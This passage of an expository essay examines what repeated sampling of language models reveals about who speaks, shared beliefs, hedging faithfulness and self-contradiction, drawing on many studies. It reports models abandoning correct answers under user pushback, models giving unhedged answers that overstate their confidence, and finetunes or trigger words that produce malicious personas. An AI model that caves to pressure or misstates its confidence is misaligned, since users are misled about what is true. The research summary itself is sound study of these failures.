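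Chalmers prefers the thread, a chain of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the last. The difference matters when a service switches models partway through, for example from a standard model to a reasoning model. The thread continues, while the instance of the old model ends. Beckmann and Butlin favor the instance here because of how a network carries information forward. A mechanism called attention lets the computation for each token use stored results from earlier tokens. In one experiment they cite, Claude had to complete a rhyme, and its activity represented the final word "rabbit" before it had written any of the line. A new model would receive the same text but would have to build its own internal states, and it might plan a different rhyme. For two samples from one prompt, thread and instance give the same result, since each sample starts its own branch.

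Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on personas, which they define as stable profiles of beliefs, values and traits that can be recognised across conversations. On what they call the instance-persona view, the speaker is one persona within one conversation, so a chat in which the persona changes has two speakers in succession. On the model-persona view, the speaker is whatever in a running model produces a given persona, wherever it appears, so all the conversations in which a model acts as its usual assistant have the same speaker.

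| Candidate | Who named Fincher and Coppola in two samples from one prompt? | What the conflict is |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One speaker | Self-contradiction |
| Conversation instance | Two speakers, with a shared past if the user regenerated a reply | Disagreement |
| Thread | Two speakers, with a shared past if the user regenerated a reply | Disagreement |
| Persona within one conversation | Two speakers, even if both have the same persona | Disagreement |
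| Persona across a model's conversations | One speaker, if both samples show the same persona | Self-contradiction |

Beckmann and Butlin consider the objection that a mind spread over many conversations could believe both *p* and not-*p*. They imagine two users who give the same persona conflicting news. They find the resulting conflict no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because in both cases different experiences explain the different beliefs. This reply does not extend to resampling, because two samples from one prompt share the same input. No difference in experience therefore explains why one names Fincher and the other Coppola.

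The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates and calls the lasting partner in a conversation an illusion. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* quotes his argument that the model's internal state at one step does little to determine its state at the next, particularly when it samples at random. If he is right, even two consecutive sentences have no common speaker. The essay replies by imagining a man who assigns different odds to several activities, draws one at random and does it. He would be the same person whether he drew a likely activity, such as eating pizza, or an unlikely one, such as taking a walk. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention preserves far more than the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction that follows 100 earlier tokens draws on them through 64,000 links. Both replies make it more plausible that one speaker lasts through a single branch of a conversation,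 but neither connects that speaker to the one on another branch.

### Testing for a shared belief

Whether separate samples behave as if they shared a belief is partly an empirical matter. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many differently worded questions about the same case. They took 500 cases from each of three domains:

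- In the medical cases, the model had to judge from a patient's profile whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- Other cases came from games of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and the model had to judge whether a particular player was a werewolf.
- The scientific cases described social science experiments, and the model had to predict which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

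For every case, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs at temperature 1, each from its own prompt. Three were judgments of probability, one given as a number and two chosen from five categories. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to recommend screening. The remaining 12 expressed four levels of risk in three ways, as a probability above which the model should act, as a bet, and as how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm. For example, a bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking above a probability of 20%. Screening is worthwhile above the same probability if a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm.

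Their statistical model gives each case a hidden value *z* between 0 and 1. The probability of a yes to decision *j* depends on *z* as follows:

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

The logit of *z* is the logarithm of *z*/(1 − *z*), and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are constants fitted for each decision. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a higher *z* always makes a yes more likely. The numerical probabilities the model states vary around *z*. If *z* is 0.15 for some patient, a coherent model should report about 15%, agree to screen at a threshold of 10%, refuse at 20%, and decline the bet at 4 to 1.

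Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on some of the cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they estimated *z* from the three probability judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse. Their main measure of success was the concordance index, which extends the AUROC to outputs of any kind and is also 0.5 by chance. Among the nine models, which ranged from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, the highly capable ones scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and *z* explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their outputs. Less capable models did much worse, and the results broadly followed the models' general ability. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

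Predictions for the best models stayed highly accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on two domains, or two ways of presenting the risk, and tested them on the third, but those for weaker models deteriorated. For the best models, the single numerical probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models were also more easily swayed by presentation, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to take an equivalent decision. The strongest model showed little of this effect.

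Each of the 16 outputs came from a separate conversation instance that did its own reasoning. For capable models, one instance's answer was a good guide to another's, so the instances evidently have a lot in common. It would have been a poor guide if every sample had a new character with its own opinions about kidney disease. Weaker models' lower scores don't show that they contain more characters, because noise would also lower the scores.

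But different speakers can share opinions. Two doctors with the same training who read the same chart will also give answers that predict each other's. One could check how well one model's answers predict another's. If they did so as well as answers from the same model predict each other, the shared number might reflect the chart more than the model. Smolin and Wilder do not claim to have shown that models literally have beliefs, and they accept that someone sceptical of such beliefs could grant all their results.

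### Beliefs that form during reasoning

Another experiment by Smolin and Wilder bears more directly on resampling. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason in words about 30 cases per domain, without asking them for a number. They sampled five passages of reasoning per case from each model, then continued each passage five times with a request for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

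Answers that followed the same passage of reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different ones, and the passage typically accounted for about half of the variation among the answers to a given case. Instances that began with the same information had thus reasoned their way to different estimates. But the proportion does not show how far apart the estimates were. If all the answers about a patient lay between 14% and 16%, the passage could still account for half of that small spread.

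Smolin and Wilder then sampled 20 passages per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. They tried to predict some of the answers that followed a passage, first from other answers that followed the same passage and then from answers that followed a different passage about the same case. Answers from a different passage usually had some predictive value, which fits the idea that instances of one model start with similar beliefs. Answers from the same passage were generally better predictors, sometimes by a lot. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is sometimes useful to distinguish an instance's beliefs from those of the base model.

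The result suggests treating direct answers differently from reasoned ones. When a model answers "Who directed *Fight Club*?" without reasoning, all its samples have the same input until the program draws the first token of the answer, so no earlier difference could make one sample come from a speaker who believes it was Fincher and another from a speaker who believes it was Coppola. When a model reasons first, one chain of reasoning may lead to Fincher and another to Coppola, and each answer can then express a belief that its own instance has formed. The result may not carry over to this case, however, because both models in the experiment were well below the current frontier and estimating the risk of disease is a different task from recalling a name.

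### Steadier personas after training

Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models. They said that the effect of further training was unclear and that the distinction between the simulator and its characters might start to break down. Today's assistants have had a lot of further training, much of it meant to give them one reliable character. Beckmann and Butlin describe a newer theory by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, in which training concentrates the probability on a helpful assistant without removing the other characters.

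Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Butlin also summarise, provide evidence for a privileged assistant. They had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the internal activity for each. The roles differed mainly along one direction, which was similar in all three models, with teachers and librarians at one end and ghosts and demons at the other. In a conversation that kept pressing a model to focus on its own experience, the model's activity drifted away from the assistant's end and it began to claim that it was conscious. When the researchers held its activity near the assistant's end, it stopped making such claims.

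Beckmann and Butlin resampled the end of a conversation of this kind with the model Qwen 3 32B. They asked "who are you?" ten times, and every answer described the model as a ghost in the machine. They then edited the stored activity from the model's earlier turns to move it towards the assistant persona, and all ten new answers described the model as a language model. Random sampling did not change the persona in either condition. They describe the experiment as preliminary, but it suggests that a persona depends partly on stored activity that all samples from one prompt share.

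Assistants can still change character. Beckmann and Butlin cite studies in which a trigger word or a carefully prepared series of examples pushed a model into a malicious persona. But these changes come from the input or from earlier fine-tuning, so they give no reason to expect two sampled answers to the same plain question about a film to come from different personas. A change of role also may not change what a model represents as true. Sturgeon and colleagues found that models' internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact when the models convincingly played historical figures.

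A helpful assistant with a steady persona can still name Fincher in one sample and Coppola in the next. But the steadier the persona, the less plausible it is that the two names come from different characters. Beckmann and Butlin point out that if training left a model with only one persona, their model-persona view would count one mind per model. The hundred answers would then have a single speaker, who named three different directors in reply to the same question.

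## Whether a confident answer misreports a divided distribution

Suppose a user asks a model who directed *Fight Club* and it answers "David Fincher", with no hedge. The answer is true, but the model would have named someone else in 60 out of 100 trials, and the reply gives no sign of this. A user who takes the name as settled overestimates how likely the model is to give it. Several research groups have tried to measure how often this happens.

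### Comparing the wording with the spread

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call a response faithful if it sounds as certain as the model is. They score an answer in three steps:

1. A judge model, Gemini Ultra, extracts the assertion *A* and rates its decisiveness, dec(*A*). This is the probability a reader would give to *A* going only by the wording. In the examples they wrote for the judge, an answer that starts with "I think" gets 0.8, and "either the first or second episode" gives each episode 0.5.
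2. The model answers the same question *k* = 20 more times, and the judge decides which of these answers contradict *A*. The confidence, conf(*A*), is the share that do not.
3. The faithfulness of a response with *n* assertions is 1 minus the average gap between the two numbers:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\,\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\,\right|$$

The confidences in the table are the shares from the running example. The table assumes that readers take a flat answer as certain and read "I'm not sure, but it may have been" as a 40% chance.

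| Answer | Decisiveness | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "David Fincher" | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "Sofia Coppola" | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| "I think it was David Fincher" | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| "I'm not sure, but it may have been David Fincher" | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| "I'm not sure, but it may have been Sofia Coppola" | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| "It was either David Fincher or Sofia Coppola" | 0.5 each | 0.40 and 0.35 | 0.88 |

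The hedged false answer about Coppola scores more than twice as high as the unhedged true answer about Fincher, because the score does not depend on who made the film. The example also shows that a perfunctory "I think" supplies only a third of the hedging needed.

Counting contradictions has an advantage over grouping answers by meaning, since "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" don't count against each other. But the judge is also told not to count a refusal to answer as a contradiction. If a model's samples were 40 "Fincher" and 60 "I don't know", its confidence score would be 1, and an unhedged "Fincher" would wrongly count as perfectly faithful.

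### What the 2024 models did

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on two sets of factual questions. With a plain prompt and greedy decoding, none of the models hedged any answer, even where their sampled answers disagreed.

A simple average of *F* would favor models that are rarely divided, because a model that never hedges gets a score equal to its average confidence. The researchers therefore sorted answers into ten bands of confidence and gave every band equal weight. They call this score cMFG, for conditional mean faithful generation. A model that never hedges gets about 0.5, and with the plain prompt the five models scored 0.52 to 0.57. When the prompt asked them to hedge where they were uncertain, the best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of the two question sets. Most of the other scores changed little.

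A score between 0.5 and 0.75, such as 0.70, is no evidence that a model hedges in the right places. A model that attaches the same hedge to every answer, with a decisiveness of 0.5, misses its confidence by 0.25 on average across the bands. It therefore scores 0.75, although its hedges don't distinguish the answers it is confident in from the ones it isn't. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence is better evidence, and Yona and colleagues found it weak. The models hedged some answers they would have repeated and flatly stated others they would not have repeated.

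Asking a model to hedge can also change its answer. One model gave Anne Rapp as the screenwriter of *Break Up* under the plain prompt, but gave Anne Meredith as a possibility under the hedging prompt. The hedge therefore describes, at best, the distribution under the hedging prompt.

### Whether newer models do better

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the test, with 16 models, ten datasets and 1,000 questions from each dataset. They also used a better judge of how certain an answer's wording sounds. On 300 hedged answers, its ratings correlated at about 0.67 with how certain people find the same phrases, compared with 0.21 for the 2024 procedure.

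Without instructions to hedge, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best simple prompt for each dataset, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. The researchers also checked whether each model sounded less certain on the datasets where it was less confident. The correlation was between −0.22 and 0.23 for 14 of the 16 models. The clear exception was Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, with a correlation of 0.65.

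Liu and colleagues then had a language model write prompts that tell a model to reflect on its own confidence and express it in words. These prompts raised faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the new answers 83% of the time. The 61% figure needs care, because switching from flat answers to the uniform half-hearted hedge would by itself raise cMFG by 50%. Their confidence estimate also differs somewhat from a resampling share, because they report taking the 20 comparison answers from beam search, which favours distinct texts, and counting them equally. A rare answer could therefore weigh as much as a common one.

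A hedge on "Fincher" still leaves out Coppola and Tarantino. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *SelfReflect*, ask whether a model can report the whole distribution in a sentence, such as "probably Fincher, but possibly Coppola or Tarantino". An ideal summary *S* would tell us as much about a further answer *B* as the samples $A_1, \ldots, A_N$ do:

$$I(S;B) = I(A_1, \ldots, A_N;B)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. To test this, the researchers take a fresh answer and blank out a word, as in "The director was David ___". A judge model predicts the missing word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 sampled answers. A larger difference between its two sets of probabilities means a worse summary.

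They applied the test to 20 models, with 3,000 questions and samples at temperature 1. The scores below are for Qwen2.5 72B, and lower is better:

| What the model produced | Score |
|---|---|
| Its ordinary greedy answer | 91 |
| A summary of all the answers it considered possible | 94 |
| The same, after reasoning step by step | 96 |
| A summary written after reading 20 of its own samples | 84 |

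Asking for a summary beat giving the greedy answer only in a few small models, and only by a point or two. Four reasoning models did 1 to 12 points worse when they reasoned about the possibilities first. Training another model on 10,000 good summaries helped on the training questions but not on new ones. Models could summarise their samples about as well as people could, but only after someone had drawn the samples and shown them to the models.

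The greedy answer is a strong baseline because it is already the best summary when all the samples agree, as they did for Qwen2.5 72B on half the questions. This model's step-by-step summaries mentioned several options on about 85% of the questions where its samples were divided, but also on about 67% of those where the samples agreed. Kirchhof and colleagues describe the summaries as nearly independent of the true spread. The 18-point gap suggests some connection, but far too little for a user to rely on.

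The newest models in these two studies, such as Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3, date from spring 2025, so the numbers may not hold for current systems. However, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, May 2026) still described language models as poor at conveying their uncertainty. It also cites studies in which reasoning models state their confidence better than other models. Those findings are compatible with the *SelfReflect* results, since rating one answer is easier than listing the alternative answers in the right proportions.

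Training may help a model express how divided its answers are. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes models on answers whose hedges match how often the models give the same answer when resampled, an approach that Yona, Geva and Matias call promising. But they point out that such data become outdated, because the right hedge depends on what the model knows and further training changes that. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a pre-registered attempt to teach the small model Gemma 3 4B to report how far its samples agree gave a negative result, and a remedy was found only after that attempt.

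### Matching one's own spread and being right

A hedge is faithful if it matches how often the model would repeat the answer, and calibrated if it matches how often such answers are true. A hedge can have either property without the other.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva imagine a model trained on conspiracy forums that has fully learned some falsehood. The model would be faithful if it stated the falsehood without hedging. A calibrated hedge ("I'm really not sure") would better reflect its reliability but misrepresent its internal confidence. Ding's results for GPT-4.1 provide a real example, since perfect faithfulness would have required expressing at least 80% confidence in science answers that were right only about half the time. For the underconfident base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested on school mathematics, faithful hedging would have discouraged users from trusting good answers.

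Yona, Geva and Matias argue for aiming at faithfulness because it is achievable. Calibration alone is easy, since a model that is right 60% of the time can attach 60% confidence to every answer. To be useful, its confidence must also separate true answers from false ones, and they doubt that models have the information to do this well. In their simulation, cutting a well-calibrated model's error rate from 25% to 5% required withholding 52% of its correct answers. Faithfulness requires only that the model report its own state, which is fully determined by its weights and input. To them, "I am confident" means that the model would probably generate the same answer again, and a false answer that meets this standard is an "honest mistake".

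But someone who reads "I'm confident it was Coppola" concludes that it probably was Coppola, not that the model would repeat itself. The 2024 formula has the same mismatch, because it compares decisiveness, which is a reader's probability that the assertion is true, with how often the model would repeat the assertion. A faithful answer can therefore still mislead readers about the film. Telling users what the hedge means would help, but most of them want to know about the film.

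Improving factual calibration also does not guarantee better faithfulness. Liu and colleagues applied two methods designed for factual calibration, and both sharply reduced faithfulness. For GPT-4o mini on one set of questions, cMFG fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with one method and to 0.21 with the other.

### Temperature, ambiguity and sampled hedges

The confidence in the formula depends on the sampling settings that produced the answers, a difficulty that Keeling and Street also raise about credences. With the same weights, an unhedged answer of "Fincher" scores 0.40 at temperature 1, 0.46 at temperature 0.5 and 1.00 under greedy decoding. If "confident" means "would give the same answer again", the last score is correct, because a model under greedy decoding would repeat the answer. But then an operator can make a model's unhedged answers honest by changing a setting, even though the change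 adds no information about who made the film. Fixing the temperature at 1, as Kirchhof and colleagues do, makes models comparable, but the resulting score doesn't measure confidence in an answer that a user received under other settings.

Samples may also differ because the question has more than one reading. Asked who "made" *Fight Club*, a model might name Fincher half the time and Chuck Palahniuk the other half. The model may be sure of both facts, in which case it should say that Fincher directed the film and Palahniuk wrote the novel, rather than "I'm not sure, but I think it was Fincher." Yona, Aharoni and Geva excluded ambiguous questions for this reason, though they had to use rough filters for one of their two datasets. *SelfReflect* includes both kinds of uncertainty, which suits its aim because a full list of answers is useful in either case. A single confidence score can't show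 whether the model is unsure or the question is ambiguous.

A third difficulty is that the model samples its hedges too. One run may produce "probably Fincher" and the next "Fincher, though I'm only guessing". *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats a stated confidence as one noisy observation. A single hedge is therefore weak evidence of the model's state, but it can still be accurate or inaccurate. In the running example, "There's a 40% chance I'd say Fincher" is true however it was sampled. Because hedges vary between runs, an evaluator should score each reply before averaging. Suppose that 40% of the replies naming Fincher are flat and the other 60% hedge so heavily that a reader gives the name no credit. The average decisiveness is then 0.4, which exactly matches the model's 40% chance of naming Fincher, but the flat replies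 score 0.4 and the hedged ones 0.6.

### What each view makes of the flat answer

If each delivered answer is a separate claim, "David Fincher" is a true claim about a film. It states no probability, so it can't misstate one. But it can still mislead, just as a witness who was unsure which of two cars he saw can mislead a court by saying "it was the blue one". Even if the car was blue, the jury will be more confident in his statement than he is. This seems to be the best description of the *Fight Club* case, and it explains why a hedge would improve an answer that is already correct.

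A confident answer fares worse if the claim lies in the distribution, because any single name leaves out at least 60% of the model's position. If the claim is the plurality answer, an unqualified "Fincher" reports it correctly and an unqualified "Coppola" misreports it, although both sound equally sure. Under a majority rule or an 80% threshold, the model has no position, so any unqualified name overstates what it holds.

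Those who think nobody asserts anything in these replies can't call any of them a misreport, but they can agree that the reader ends up overconfident. If different samples have different speakers, whether a confident answer is faithful depends on whether the division is between speakers or within one. Three characters who are each certain of a different director would all be faithful in answering without hedging, while one unsure character would not be. The formula can't distinguish these cases because it pools the samples.

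Suppose a reasoning model's chain of thought settles on Fincher, and 98 of 100 answers continued from that chain name him, but only 40 of 100 fresh runs do. An unhedged answer then matches the state of this conversation instance but misrepresents the spread of the model's answers across fresh runs. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) moves towards the narrower comparison, with answers continued from the same chain, by scoring individual steps of the reasoning. The figure from fresh runs is the relevant one for a user deciding whether to trust the name, because the chain that led to Fincher was itself a chance draw.

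## When conflicting answers make a model wrong or inconsistent

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from published marketing and management research was true or false. They sent the same prompt ten times per hypothesis and compared each answer with the original study's finding. They did not report a temperature. In the 2025 round, which used GPT-5 mini, 80% of the answers were right. The model was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times on 13.9%.

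A model that is wrong ten times out of ten is still consistent. GPT-5 mini gave the same answer every time on 86.8% of the hypotheses, which is the sum of the two figures and the consistency rate reported in the paper's results. Washington State University's press release, *AI gets a D*, instead offered the 73% figure as evidence that ChatGPT was inconsistent, and the headline of SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT Was Asked the Same Question 10 Times* added that the answers kept changing.

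Reports like these run together four statements, which the *Fight Club* example keeps apart:

| Statement | When the model says Fincher 40 times, Coppola 35 and Tarantino 25 |
|---|---|
| This answer was false | Yes for "Coppola" and "Tarantino", no for "Fincher" |
| The model answers falsely at some rate | Yes, 60% of the time |
| The model's usual answer is false | No, because its most frequent answer is Fincher |
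| The model contradicts itself | Only if one speaker gave the conflicting answers |

If each delivered answer is a separate claim, we need only the answer and the facts to say the model is wrong, and the error rate measures how many of its claims are false. To say the model contradicts itself, we must also assume that the same speaker made both claims. If only the most frequent answer counts as the model's claim, the model is right about *Fight Club*, and resampling can't make it contradict itself because it makes only one claim per question.

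On the view that the claim lies in the distribution, a 40/35/25 split among three answers is as consistent as thinking that any of three horses might win a race. The model is incoherent only when its credences on related questions fail to fit together, which the norms in Hofweber and colleagues rule out. If different samples have different speakers, conflicting answers are disagreements between those speakers, and the error rate describes the group. Someone who thinks that the model asserts nothing can still count how often it produces a false sentence, and a user needs that count to decide whether to rely on the model.

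### What disagreement reveals about error

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *p*, and each sample is independent. Two samples disagree if the first is right and the second wrong, or the reverse:

$$P(\text{disagree}) = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

The disagreement rate is 18% at both *p* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.1, so someone who sees only how often the answers conflict can't tell whether the model is right 90% of the time or 10% of the time. The rate peaks at 50% when *p* is one half, and falls to zero when the model is always right or always wrong.

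When a question has only one true answer, disagreement sets a minimum for the error rate. Every conflicting pair contains at least one false answer, so the error rate must be at least half the disagreement rate. For *Fight Club*, two samples conflict about 66% of the time, so at least 33% of the answers are false. The actual figure is 60%, partly because some conflicting pairs, such as Coppola and Tarantino, contain no true answer. Disagreement doesn't set a maximum for the error rate, since a model that always gives the same answer may be wrong every time.

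The Cicek results show how much an average can hide. If GPT-5 mini had had an 80% chance of being right on every hypothesis, its ten answers would have agreed on only about 11% of them. They agreed on 86.8%, so most of its errors fell on particular hypotheses that it nearly always got wrong. It had a strong tendency to answer "true", and only 16.4% of its answers were right when the original study had failed to support the hypothesis. Cicek and colleagues advise managers to ask a question several times and compare the outputs. That would have exposed none of the errors on the 13.9% of hypotheses where the model was wrong every time. (They also concede that a published finding is not always true, so some of these "errors" may be correct.)

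Other repeated tests have also found stable errors. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) collected twelve answers to each of its questions about legal documents. When all twelve agreed, three language models were right 86% to 92% of the time. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, GPT-4o gave the same answer twice to 166 of 237 exam questions, and 24 of those repeated answers were wrong. In *Notes2Skills* (2026), three versions of a system for reading laboratory notebooks each chose the same action in all five calls for every file, but their chance-corrected agreement with the correct actions was 0.09, 0.00 and 1.00.

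A model's answers can also change while its error rate stays steady. *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice* reports five attempts at a 335-question exam. GPT-3.5 scored between 60% and 62% each time, yet between 21% and 33% of its answers changed from one attempt to the next. It made about the same number of mistakes each time, but partly on different questions. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but any model can show this pattern when it corrects about as many old mistakes as it makes new ones.

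### Contradictions within an answer or a conversation

The clearest contradictions occur inside a single answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) defines such a contradiction as two claims about the same thing, under the same conditions, that can't both be true, where neither claim is withdrawn or presented as merely an alternative. An answer that gives one date and then corrects it therefore doesn't count as a contradiction.

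*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of a model contradicting itself within one answer. Asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, the model said yes, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share just under half. The researchers found inconsistencies in 3 of 12 wrong answers that came with explanations, and in none of 12 right ones. The sample is too small to estimate a rate, but it suggests that a careful reader can catch some errors without resampling. Nearly every account of who is speaking assigns a whole answer to one speaker, and the model had its "yes" in the input when it produced the population figures. If any contradiction counts as one speaker being inconsistent, this one does.

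A reversal later in a conversation is different, because the new answer usually replaces the old one. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a student working on a statistics question whose correct option was (b). ChatGPT chose (b) four times and kept that answer when the student told it to say (a). When the student resubmitted the same question, ChatGPT apologised and chose (a). It went back to (b) on another resubmission, and finally chose (a) after a further protest. The model's input changed each time, even when the question didn't, because the conversation had grown.

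Apologizing and giving a new answer withdraws the earlier claim, so ChatGPT did not claim both (a) and (b) at once. Its mistake was to abandon a true claim when the student had given no reason to doubt it. A person who did this would seem weak or careless rather than self-contradictory.

Random sampling could explain some reversals, but not the largest effects. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), researchers replied "You are wrong!" to each model's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 131 correct answers to 49, abandoning 93 correct answers and correcting 11 wrong ones. Resampling from an unchanged distribution would have changed answers in both directions and left the expected number of correct ones the same, so the model was deferring to the user. Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 169 to 166. Llama 4 Scout rose from 73 to 77, with 18 corrections and 14 new errors, a pattern that could be little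 more than resampling.

### Contradictions between samples

A well-known early study of "self-contradiction" mostly concerned sentences that no reader would have seen together. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, asked four models to describe people and things that have Wikipedia pages, then tested each sentence in three steps:

1. A program extracted a fact from the sentence as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "He", "was born" and a date.
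2. The same model received the text up to that point, with the object left blank, and wrote a new sentence to fill the gap.
3. A language model judged whether the old and new sentences contradicted each other. Human annotators supplied the verdicts for the main results.

ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955, but in its second sentence it gave the year as 1960. According to Wikipedia, he was born in 1957. The test produced at least one contradiction for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences. Across models, the rate ranged from 15.7% for GPT-4 to 22.9% for the small open model Vicuna-13B.

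These percentages do not mean that one sentence in six contradicted another in the same description. The original text contained only one birth date, which was false, and no contradiction. The procedure also differed from exact resampling because the second request named the fact to supply. In addition, the original descriptions were sampled at temperature 1, while the OpenAI models wrote the second sentences at temperature 0.

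In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs, both sentences were false, so a contradiction usually meant that the model lacked the fact, not that it knew the fact and had made one mistake. Mündler and colleagues valued checking for contradictions because it exposes a falsehood without any outside source, and annotators could not resolve 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions using online text.

Later work examines more carefully whether conflicting samples indicate a fault. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) identify two causes of conflict that don't. One is the ambiguity that also complicates scores for hedging. The other is indifference, where a model has no preference but the format forces it to choose. They cite a study in which researchers made models choose between lives in different countries. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o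 chose it in every comparison.

They therefore wrote 175 short questions with a single reading and either high stakes or a clear answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They sent each question 20 times in identical form, mostly at default settings. A judge model then sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Two answers are incompatible if "no single agent could sincerely stand behind both". A model that always answers that the question is unclear counts as holding one position.

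Sixteen OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-4o mini to Claude Fable 5, were mostly consistent. Each took a single position on between 71% and 94% of the questions. The researchers calculated entropy from the share of answers taking each position, and the average was 0.06. A question where one answer in 20 differs from the rest has an entropy of about 0.20, so a model would average 0.06 if this happened on roughly three questions in ten and its answers agreed on the others.

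Clear questions about values and safety are much easier to answer consistently than questions about a little-known person's birth date, so these figures don't show that models have improved since 2023. Twenty samples can also miss rare answers. A position with a 1% chance of appearing in each sample would be absent from all twenty about 82% of the time.

Graham and colleagues found far more conflict in narrow finetunes, models trained further on one kind of data, often to study how misbehaviour spreads. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code had an average entropy of 0.89, equivalent to about 2.4 equally common positions per question. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. It had also become somewhat worse at mathematics, so general damage may explain part of the result, but other finetunes were inconsistent without this decline.

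One of the other finetunes gives a reason to doubt that these samples, which conflict about who is speaking, come from different speakers. Its training data matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, and it was as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked "Who are you?" A character who thought he was Hitler would not usually think the user was Hitler too, so dividing the samples among characters does not turn this output into several coherent points of view.

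An ordinary assistant is more like a help desk whose clerks give opposite advice. Conflicting sampled answers are a failing of the deployed system, even if the assistant never contradicts itself within a single conversation.

### Contradictions between wordings

Rewording a question often changes a model's answer more than repeating the question does. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) used a model at temperature 0 to classify research questions and measured agreement between sets of labels with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two sets match. Repeating the prompt gave values between 0.90 and 0.95, while an equivalent rewording gave 0.68 on one judgement and 0.72 on another.

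Such differences can persist however many samples one takes. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) identified pairs of differently phrased questions on which models were biased towards one answer. About 77% of the pairs remained when the number of samples per question was raised from 20 to 100. A lasting difference counts more heavily against the model than a conflict between two samples, because it can't be attributed to chance. On the plurality view, the model also contradicts itself if its most frequent answer is yes to one wording and no to an equivalent one.

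Values are a harder case because it is less clear which questions are equivalent. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They deliberately varied the inputs, comparing answers across paraphrases, related questions, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the distance between the probability distributions over the option tokens instead of sampling answers. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and about 0.46 when a model switches completely between two options.

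Large models were about as consistent as the 165 human participants, or more so. Across related questions on a topic, people's average distance was 0.29 and Llama 3's was 0.19, where a lower distance means more consistent answers. Llama 3's distance was about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights.

The comparison with people is less favourable to the models than it looks. Each person's answer counted as 100% for one option, so any change of mind counted as a complete shift, whereas a model that moved from 60% "support" to 40% registered only a small one. The measure also does not capture disagreement between samples on the same question. A model that gave "support" and "oppose" equal probability under every wording would score as perfectly consistent, though two samples would conflict half the time.

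Related questions can also have different answers without contradiction. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a person may think euthanasia morally wrong and still want it to be legal. In *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), a Stanford HAI news article about the study, Moore concludes only that models that vary this much on controversial topics don't have the values people ascribe to them, because someone with a bias acts similarly in many circumstances. He adds that perfect consistency is often undesirable, since one may want a model to represent a range of ideas.

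### Questions with no settled answer

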